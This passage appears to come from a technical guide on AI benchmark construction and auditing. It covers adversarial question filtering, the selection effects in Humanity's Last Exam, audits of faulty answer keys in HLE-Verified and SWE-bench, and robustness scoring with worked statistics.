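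AFLite's inventors applied it to a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test questions. Phang and colleagues adapted it to filter only the test questions. They trained their classifiers on the training questions alone, and in each round they removed every test question above the threshold, with no limit on the number removed. The first round usually removed more than half of the test questions, and it tended to remove more when the filter model was stronger.

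### How Humanity's Last Exam got its questions

Among benchmarks made by choosing questions that models fail, Humanity's Last Exam is the most prominent for current models. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, which left little room to measure progress (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Nature published a later version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

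Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone with an accepted question. Contributors had to supply a short, checkable answer and a full solution. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer.

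Before submitting a question, the contributor tested it on the filter models, which were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question was text-only. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass with one correct answer, since a model might guess. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for instance by adding options.

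The platform logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, organisers and trained reviewers approved the best questions, which became a public set of 2,700 and a separate private set. After the release, the organisers removed questions with reported errors and questions that a web search could easily answer, replaced some of them from a reserve, and settled on 2,500. The answers have since been checked further, including by a project called HLE-Verified.

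The 70,000 figure counts attempts, so it can include several versions of one question. An exact-answer question was rejected if any one of the filter models answered it correctly. The figure therefore does not mean that models could answer four-fifths of experts' questions.

The next table has the first results on the text-only questions, which all eight models could attempt. Calibration error is roughly the typical gap, in percentage points, between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

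| Model | Filter model? | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3 | 88 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 82 |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4 | 80 |

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores are partly by design and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the full exam, whereas random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which have five options each, would earn nearly 5%. This suggests that the filter removed questions GPT-4o answered correctly by luck as well as those it could answer reliably. The filter also inflates the calibration errors of the models used in it, because it excluded most questions that they answered correctly,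 with justified confidence.

The comparison between o1 and o3-mini is doubtful for the same reason. The exam excluded nearly every question that o1 answered correctly during collection, but o3-mini was not used as a filter. Some of the 5.6-point gap may come from this difference. But Grok 2 was not a filter model either and scored only 3.2%, so the questions were hard for models of that generation in general.

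### Scores in late 2026

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would score above 50% on *Humanity's Last Exam* by the end of 2025. On the organisers' own leaderboard, hosted by Scale Labs, the top score in late 2026 is 54.8% (±1.9 points), with a calibration error of 39. The runner-up scores 46.5%, with a much better calibration error of 20, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 46.1%.

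Other published figures use different questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ran only the 2,158 text-only questions, and Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 55.5%, in August 2026. In October the company replaced the exam in its composite index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's makers, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a higher score for Google's new model than for any of these three.

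The difference between 55.5% and 68% therefore reflects both better models and a changed set of questions, so it doesn't measure two months' progress alone. Comparisons within HLE-Diamond are safer. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but Opus 5.5 scores 58% on the knowledge half and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%, so the whole gap between them comes from the knowledge questions.

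### Where the zero comes from

Two worked examples show how much of a low score selection can create by itself.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly each time it is run. An evaluator tests it once and builds a benchmark from the 500 or so questions it fails. The evaluator could report that the model scores zero on this benchmark, but that score is due entirely to how the questions were selected. They are no harder for the model than the discarded ones, and if the evaluator runs the model on them again, it will get about half right.

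Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes selection more useful. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 500 of the questions and a 10% chance on the other 500, so it still averages 50%. In a single run, it fails about 50 of the easy questions and 450 of the hard ones. When retested on those 500 failures, it gets about 45 right from each group, for a total of 90, or 18%. The selected questions are therefore harder than average, but not as hard as the model's 0% score on them in the first run suggested.

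In general, if *p* is the model's chance of success on a question, that question survives with probability 1 − *p*. The expected score on a retest is then

average of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ average of (1 − *p*).

The retest score is zero only if the model always gets each question right or always gets it wrong. The more its answers vary between runs, the further the score rises above zero. On Humanity's Last Exam, the filter models scored 2.7 to 8.0% on the full set, which Phan and colleagues attribute to noise of this kind. Scores this low mean that the filter models had mostly failed because the questions were hard for them, rather than through bad luck.

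Choosing questions that one model fails can also make equally accurate models appear far apart. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent, so B is just as accurate on the questions A fails as on the rest. The evaluator keeps only A's 400 failures. B answers 240 of them correctly and still scores 60%. A scores zero, 60 points below B, on the run used to select the questions, and it will score zero on every later run if it makes the same mistakes each time.

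In practice, models trained on similar data share many errors. If B fails 70% of the questions that A fails, it scores 30% on the selected set. B's advantage over A is then smaller, but it still comes from how the questions were selected.

### What happened to the rankings of 18 models

Phang and colleagues measured these effects by using each of 18 models in turn as the AFLite filter on test questions from four datasets, then scoring all 18 models on the remaining questions. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, and the other two consist of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

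Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and filtering with stronger models made them harder still. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MNLI test set. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, no model scored above 45%.

The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter and was most distorted on the inference datasets. On the multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the rankings may be noisier because all 18 models score between about 35% and 45% after heavy filtering, so a few answers can move a model several places.

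The other main result is harder to explain by noise. When a model was tested on questions it had filtered itself, it nearly always fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. No model rose, although random variation should have moved at least some of the middling models up. This is good evidence that a model is at a disadvantage on questions it filtered, and the effect appeared even though the tested copy and the filtering copy had been trained separately from the same starting point.

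Filtering also selected for disputed questions. Five people had labelled each question in the inference datasets, and at least three of them had to agree. The stronger the filter model, the less the labellers agreed on the questions that remained. Such questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. A strong model that gives the best answer to a mislabelled question is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question.

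These models were small by current standards, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Phang and colleagues trained them for each task. The arithmetic of selection also applies to a 2026 model, but the ranking changes may differ in size. Humanity's Last Exam provides only a weak check on this, because no one has a version filtered by a different set of models to compare it with.

### Whether the remaining questions still represent the task

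Samuel Bowman (one of Phang's co-authors) and George Dahl made a broader objection in 2021. They argued that an adversarial test set is bound to give current models low scores, but obscures the abilities that the benchmark was supposed to measure. For example, a reading test might cover names, dates and arithmetic. If the filter model handles names well, filtering removes most of the questions about names. A later model that is bad with names can then get a high score, because few questions about names remain.

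Defenders of selection reply that easy questions provide little information. A question that every model answers correctly can't help rank them, but evaluators still have to pay to run it. The same complaint, that models' scores were too close together, led to Humanity's Last Exam.

CritPt v2, a recent physics benchmark, has 70 research-level questions. For its index, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models always solve the dropped questions, their scores on all 70 would be 84% and about 78%. In that case, dropping the questions widens the gap from about 6 points to 11 but doesn't change the order.

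The same 40 questions produce the whole difference in both cases, so the wider gap is hardly any more certain statistically, even though it looks more decisive. Dropping the easy questions makes the test cheaper to run, but the results no longer show that both models can already answer most of the original questions, which matters a great deal to someone who wants a physics assistant.

So the defenders are right about ranking, as long as test builders remove only questions that every model solves. Their argument does not cover questions removed because one particular model solves them, since those questions could still have separated the other models. It also does not apply to estimating ordinary performance. Bowman and Dahl's objection still holds for that purpose, and expert review of the remaining questions cannot restore the removed ones.

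Test makers can also choose questions less strictly than in either procedure. For Humanity's First Exam, Google's test of easy questions, Kelly and colleagues chose seed questions partly because it would be surprising if a leading model failed them.

### Choices that limit the damage

Using several filter models spreads the penalty across developers but doesn't remove it. If the evaluator in the earlier example keeps only questions that both A and B fail, about 160 remain and both models score zero on them. A third model of equal ability, with independent errors, still scores 60%. The filter models can now be compared with each other but not with new models, which is usually the comparison people want. Phang and colleagues therefore advise against using the filter models to measure the set's difficulty, and recommend testing a wide range of other models. They also point out that combining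 filters would cost more and would not stop the process from favouring disputed questions.

Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck. Suppose the evaluator required three failures in a row in the example with an easy half and a hard half. Almost none of the easy questions would be kept, about 365 of the hard ones would, and the retest score would drop from 18% to about 10%, which is the model's true success rate on hard questions. With the coin-toss model, three failures leave about 125 questions and the retest score is still 50%, because all questions are equally hard for that model. In either case, the evaluator should publish the score from a fresh run, never from the runs used to choose the questions.

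CritPt's hard subset uses repeated attempts to identify easy questions rather than hard ones. A question was dropped only if seven models each answered it correctly five times, making 35 correct attempts. If each attempt had a 95% chance of success, a question would pass all 35 only about 17% of the time, so few of the dropped questions can have passed by luck. The remaining risk is that a model outside the seven could fail some of the 30 dropped questions, and its score on the subset would not reflect those failures.

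Evaluators can address much of Bowman and Dahl's objection with little extra work by setting aside a random sample of the candidate questions before filtering and reporting every model's score on both sets. The unfiltered score estimates performance on the task as the writers conceived it, and the filtered score estimates performance on the hard part. If two models rank in a different order on the two sets, selection may be responsible. This works best when the writers are not trying to beat a model. The attempts logged for Humanity's Last Exam would make a poor comparison set, because contributors wrote them to win a prize and beat a set of filter models.

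Private questions protect against a different problem, the leaking of public questions into training data. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or withheld answers. The protection varies within the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the CritPt subset is private and each model attempts it five times, while HLE-Diamond is public and each model attempts it once. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for detecting models that have overfitted to the public questions, and a second private set made from late contributions. But Scale Labs reports no scores on private questions, so outsiders cannot yet use them to check whether the public scores are too high.

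Any fixed selection also becomes outdated, because it targets models that people soon stop using. Humanity's Last Exam used models from 2024 to filter its questions, and the leading models of late 2026 answer about half of them correctly. Its makers maintain a revised version, HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set, which is another round of selection. If "easy" means that the current leading models get a question right, the replacement lowers their scores more than other models' scores, for the reasons that applied to o1 in 2025.

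Renewing a benchmark's questions also means that old and new scores are not directly comparable. When Artificial Analysis revised its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, it removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Models tested on both versions scored 2 points lower on average on the new one. Testing the same models on both versions lets readers separate the effect of changing the questions from differences between models. Otherwise, a new model's lower score on the renewed benchmark could come from either.

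## Checking that the questions and the answer key are right

A question with a wrong reference answer looks like a hard question, because good models fail it. Selecting the questions that models fail therefore keeps nearly all the defective ones and discards most of the sound ones.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 candidate questions, and 30 of them (3%) have a wrong answer key. A model matches a wrong key only by luck or by repeating the author's mistake, so suppose the filter models fail 98% of these 30 questions but only 10% of the 970 sound ones. If the benchmark keeps only the questions the models fail, it will contain about 29 defective questions and 97 sound ones. About 23% of it will be defective, nearly eight times the share among the candidates.

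In general, if *d* is the share of candidates with a defect, *q* is the failure rate on defective questions and *r* is the failure rate on sound ones, the defective share of the kept questions is

*dq* ÷ (*dq* + (1 − *d*)*r*).

The next table keeps *d* at 3% and *q* at 98% and varies only how often the filter models fail sound questions.

| Failure rate on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Defective questions kept | Defective share |
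|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 29 | 6% |
| 10% | 97 | 29 | 23% |
| 2% | 19 | 29 | 60% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, and it also affects unfiltered benchmarks. Once models can answer most of the sound questions, defects cause a growing share of their remaining failures.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine the 98 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, was marked wrong. The physicists blamed the question or the answer key in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in only 8. With 86 flawed questions among the 202 text-only physics questions, a perfect physicist could expect to score only about 57%. GPT-5.6-Sol's 47% was not far below that.

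When Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, the model's score rose from 47% to 79%. Nearly all of that rise comes from dividing by fewer questions, because 47% of 202 is about 95 correct answers, and 95 out of 116 is 82%. The new score is therefore only as reliable as the physicists' decisions about which questions to exclude. They saw the model's answers while deciding, which may have made them more willing to judge a question faulty.

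### How HLE-Verified rechecked the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check and repair all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They treated each question as three parts (the problem, the final answer and the author's worked solution) and worked in two stages.

In the first stage, they looked for questions that were usable as they stood.

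1. Outside experts judged whether each of the three parts was valid.
2. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. If strong models failed systematically, experts could take another look.
3. Alibaba's own experts weighed this evidence and accepted a question only if they were satisfied with both the problem and the answer.

Only 668 questions passed. In the second stage, the team tried to repair the others without changing what they tested.

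1. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the problem, then the solution, then the answer.
2. Models proposed further corrections.
3. Alibaba's experts chose one version or combined several, and rejected any question they still could not verify.

This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 are labelled uncertain, with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Many engineering and humanities questions are therefore labelled uncertain because they are hard to check, and they may well be sound.

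Zhai and colleagues sorted the defects into 19 categories. Five concern the problem, such as ambiguity or missing information. Ten concern the worked solution, such as circular reasoning or a theorem applied where it does not hold. The remaining four concern the answer, which may be incorrect, incomplete, ill-defined or badly formatted. In all five subjects, most of the defects in answers were plain errors, from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The defects in problems varied more. In computer science, 95% of them were errors in notation or terminology, while in physics the most common defect was ambiguity.

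They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. In this table, "revised questions" are those whose problem or answer changed. Questions where only the worked solution changed are not included, because the solution does not affect the score.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Accuracy, revised questions (%) | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
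| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 |

Accuracy rose by about 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the revised questions. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 on the revised questions, so if its whole gain came from them, they make up about 26% of the text-only exam. The gains of most other models give a similar figure. About a quarter of the questions therefore have a fault that affects scoring, a much smaller share than the 1,143 revisions suggest.

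Calibration error also fell sharply on the revised questions. Most of this improvement probably came from higher accuracy, because the models' average confidence rose by only 2 to 11 points on questions whose faulty wording had been repaired. As with the faulty τ-bench tasks, much of the apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers being marked wrong.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that low confidence could help find faulty questions. Because the shift is small, low confidence is a weak signal of faulty wording. It is also unlikely to reveal a wrong answer key, since the model's input is the same whether the key is right or wrong.

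### Whether the repairs favoured the models

HLE-Verified used models to help with both checking and repairs, so the new answer key may have moved towards answers that models tend to give. The prompt for the models that proposed corrections included answers from earlier models. An expert who sees several models agree may also accept their answer too readily.

One of the published corrections shows how this could happen. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what share of the draft should be accepted when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. The revisers changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. But if the question's writer wanted to test practical knowledge of the hardware, the revision replaced an expert's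 answer with a textbook one.

The scores also show a suspicious pattern. Assuming 26% of the questions were revised, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the rest of the exam and 52% on the revised questions, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 24% and 43%. The revised questions were easier for both models and much less effective at separating strong models from weak ones.

The way questions were selected offers an innocent explanation. A sound question entered the exam because the filter models could not answer it, whereas a question with a wrong key may have entered only because of that error. With a corrected key, the second question is likely to be easier than the first. Alibaba's own model gained no more than its competitors did, so the revision shows no sign of favouring Qwen in particular.

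We can't tell these explanations apart from the scores alone. A better test would have experts solve a random sample of the revised questions without seeing any model's answer or the new key. If they usually reached the answers in the new key, the repairs would be sound. Until somebody does this, the large gains are good evidence that the original answer key had many errors, but they may overstate how well models do on the corrected questions.

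### FutureHouse and the exam's makers

An earlier audit, from July 2025, covered only chemistry and biology. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's answers with published literature. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, and released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

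FutureHouse also criticised the original review process, in which reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if it would take more than about five minutes. This saved time on thousands of difficult questions but left much of the responsibility for accuracy with authors who were competing for prizes. An author who had made a mistake would have seen every model "fail" and taken this as a sign of a good question.

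Phan and colleagues responded by having experts solve a sample of questions in full, and estimated the rate of expert disagreement with the answer key at 15.4% for the whole exam. A targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. This rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when a question counted as disputed if even one reviewer disagreed with the key.

The makers' point about dissent is reasonable, because one reviewer may not know the obscure paper that settles a question. It also applies to the physics audit, in which each question received a single label from an expert in the subfield. But it explains only part of the difference between the estimates, and even the lowest estimate is large. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and those errors could account for differences of a few points between leading models.

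### Finding mislabelled items with a classifier

Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so evaluators often use a program to choose which ones people should check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio, using a method called confident learning.

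1. Train a classifier and have it give a probability for every possible label of each item. The classifier must not have trained on the item it is judging, or it could simply repeat the given label.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often items of each true class carry each label. A photograph of a tiger is more likely to carry the label "cheetah" than "CD player", and the method allows for this.
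3. Add up the estimated mislabelled items to get a total.
4. Rank the items by the probability of the given label minus that of the most likely alternative, and flag the lowest-ranked items up to that total.

Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with its label. On average, the crowdworkers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors, ranging from 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90% for a set of audio clips. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets, and it could be higher because nobody checked the unflagged items.

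Errors are also easier to detect than to correct. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, but a majority agreed on the program's proposed label for only 1,428 of them. In the other cases, the image showed several objects or neither of the suggested ones, or the workers could not agree. The program also flagged unusual but correctly labelled pictures, such as a view from an aeroplane's cockpit.

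Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models they compared. But they calculated that a smaller image classifier would overtake a larger one on ImageNet if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points. Adversarial selection can easily cause a rise that large, as the first example showed.

Confident learning needs a fixed list of labels, so it suits image classification and multiple-choice tests but can't be applied directly to open-ended questions, where a correct answer can take many forms.

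### Using many models to find suspicious questions

Evaluators can find possible errors in language-model benchmarks by looking for questions that models answer in unexpected ways. In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues released cleaned "platinum" versions of several benchmarks, using disagreement between models to decide which questions people should examine. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) includes a later comparison that covers 997 GSM8K questions. According to the annotations by Vendrow and colleagues, 88 of those questions were ambiguous or had a wrong key. A few bad questions can decide the ranking when all the models are close to a perfect score. The paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom on GSM8K before a revision and second from top afterwards.

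MMLU-Redux, by Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, is a manually re-annotated version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU. Manual review can catch a wrong answer in the key even when every model gives the same wrong answer, which a search for disagreements between the models and the key would miss. But it is slow when a benchmark has thousands of specialised questions.

Truong and colleagues used a more systematic statistical test, which assumes that models that do well overall should succeed more often on a sound question than models that do badly. They measured how strongly success on each question correlates with success on every other question. A low or negative correlation suggests a fault. For example, the answer marked correct for one MMLU question is that lactate in the blood falls during intense exercise. A model that is good at physiology is marked wrong on this question, while a weaker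 model may be marked right.

Truong and colleagues used this test to choose 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks for people with relevant knowledge to check. In one benchmark, 84% of the 50 questions had a real fault, the highest share among the nine. The search also found 16 faulty GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes.

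The test can also flag sound questions that need a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. A more serious problem on an adversarially selected set is that the test cannot flag questions every model fails, because the results do not vary and there is no correlation to calculate. The arithmetic of selection implies that defects should be most common among these questions, so experts have to check them directly.

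Many of the faults Truong and colleagues found were in the grader. On one GSM8K question, for example, it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Ansari and colleagues found a similar problem in PHYBench, a physics benchmark whose grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. The grader caused 40 of the 56 apparent errors they examined there. An evaluator who checks only the question and the key will miss faults like these, so the audit must include the models' answers.

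Language models can do some of this checking. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions. People judged about 30 of them faulty, nearly all because of the grader. When o1 called a question faulty, it was right 98% of the time. But grader faults are unusually easy to recognise, so this result is weak evidence of how well o1 would find a wrong answer key in research-level chemistry.

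### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. The model reads a report of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests, which act as the answer key, check whether the change is correct. Three experts reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024, yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in many of the tasks.

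OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

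The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because nobody re-examined the other 362 tasks. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks made up much of the remaining room for improvement.

Faulty tasks can also reward a model for having seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and that it had learned from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of the faulty tests and this contamination.

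OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, confirmed faults in 200 of them. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 faulty. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

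The engineers judged each task before they saw the automated analysis, which is better than showing reviewers the suspected fault first. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, so their results do not show how often they would call a sound task broken. Mixing in unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which they were, would have measured this.

Most of these audits concentrated on questions that models failed. Such audits tend to raise scores because they can find correct answers marked wrong but miss wrong answers marked right. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro found that the most common problem in 9.4% of its tasks was tests that checked too little, which could let an incomplete solution pass. An evaluator should therefore also check a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted.

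### Checking altered questions

Altered questions need a further check, because accidentally changing the correct answer can look like a weakness in the model. If 5% of the altered questions have a wrong key and the model answered the original versions of those questions correctly, its accuracy can fall by up to 5 percentage points even if it is perfectly robust.

Before checking the answers, the evaluator should confirm that the alteration reached the model. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that was meant to change the format of benchmark questions. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of the changes reached the text that the scoring program used. The model would have received the original question each time and appeared completely robust. The evaluator can catch this fault with little effort by comparing the final prompts before and after the alteration.

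The evaluator then draws a random sample from each family of alterations. A single sample from the whole set could contain mostly harmless typos and very few negations, which are much more likely to change the answer. Even if a reviewer finds no faults in 100 questions, the true fault rate could be as high as about 3%.

People should solve the sampled altered questions without seeing the original question, the key or any model's answer. Someone who knows the expected answer is 72 may read an ambiguous sentence in the way that gives 72. Other people should solve the original versions, to show how often human solvers make mistakes without the alteration. If solvers miss 7% of the originals and 8% of the altered questions, the alteration has probably done little harm. If they miss 20% of the altered questions, some of the keys may be wrong or the questions may have become harder, and someone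 needs to read the answers to find out which.

If the formula behind a template-based question is wrong, recalculating the answer with the same formula will repeat the error. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks that ask models to apply written policies, found errors of this kind. A person who works out the answer from the question alone can catch them, because they don't rely on the formula.

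At least two people should judge each sampled question independently, and the evaluator should report how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading when nearly all the questions are sound. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of the alterations and agree on 92% of them. If they had given their approvals at random, they would still have agreed on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

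kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here the chance-corrected agreement is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The reviewers agree on 92% of the questions but mostly disagree about which ones are faulty.

A third reviewer can settle some of these disagreements. If doubt remains, the evaluator can leave the question out of the main score and publish it in a separate list, as Zhai and colleagues did with their 689 uncertain questions.

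## Scoring robustness, with error bars

When the questions and answer key are sound, a robustness test produces a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each question and a column for each run of each version. Evaluators can turn this grid into several scores, which suit different uses of a model. Some scores fall even when the alterations have no effect on the model.

### The main scores

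Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 questions correctly in their original wording (90%) and 430 correctly after the questions are altered (86%). The net loss of 20 correct answers reflects 30 answers that changed from right to wrong and 10 that changed from wrong to right.

| Score | Calculation | In the example | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness drop | Original accuracy minus altered accuracy | 4 points | Accuracy lost to the alteration |
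| Accuracy ratio | Altered accuracy divided by original accuracy | 0.96 | Share of the original accuracy that remains |
| Share of results changed | Changed results divided by all questions | 8% | How often the result depends on the wording |
| Worst-case accuracy | Share of questions right in every version | 84% | Accuracy when each question comes in its least favourable version |
| pass@k | Share of questions right at least once in k runs | – | Success with k chances |
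| pass^k | Share of questions right in all k runs | – | Success when every run has to work |

The drop and the ratio can rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 80% loses as many points as one that falls from 40% to 30%, but the first keeps 89% of its original accuracy and the second keeps 75%. Neither score is much use for a model that started close to guessing. On questions with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a model that scores 30% on the originals has only about 5 points to lose and will look robust. Evaluators should therefore publish accuracy on both the original and the adversarial questions, so that readers can calculate either score.

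### Taking the worst of several noisy results

Many evaluators try several alterations and report the one that lowered the score most. This exaggerates the drop, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by chance.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, however the evaluator words them. Its score still varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the evaluator tries ten rewordings, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 2 points below 90% on average, or nearly 5 points below with 100 questions. An evaluator who reports the lowest score would therefore report a drop of that size even though the rewordings had no effect.

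The exaggeration is far greater when the evaluator takes the worst result for each question separately. With five versions of every question, the same model gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Its worst-case accuracy is 31 points below its ordinary accuracy, entirely because of random variation between runs. The exaggeration is smaller when a model's answers vary less, and there is none if the model gives the same answer every time.

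Entrants in the AIMO competition predict whether a model will still solve a problem after it has been altered. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe the labelling rule in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, a paper about their own entry. The organisers take problems that a model solved on every attempt, alter them in up to seven ways, and find the largest drop in accuracy. They call the model's success "robust" if that drop is at most 10 points and "spurious" if it is at least 25, and they leave the cases in between unlabelled.

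The gap between the thresholds removes some borderline cases, but luck can still produce a "spurious" label. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on every version and makes ten attempts at each. It has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right on a given version, and about a 40% chance of doing so on at least one of seven versions.

Evaluators can correct for this by rerunning the original question as many times as there are altered versions and taking the worst result from those runs too. Only the difference between the two worst results is evidence of sensitivity to wording. Evaluators can also use one set of runs to find the most damaging alteration and a fresh set to score it.

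### pass@k and pass^k

Reruns also let evaluators measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. pass@k suits tasks where answers can be checked, as when a programmer generates four versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests. pass^k suits tasks where every answer goes straight to a user. Agent evaluators adopted pass^k from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service.

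An evaluator normally runs each question more than k times and averages over all the ways of choosing k of those runs. If a model answers correctly in *c* of *n* runs, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, then

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, k) ÷ C(*n*, k)

pass^k = C(*c*, k) ÷ C(*n*, k).

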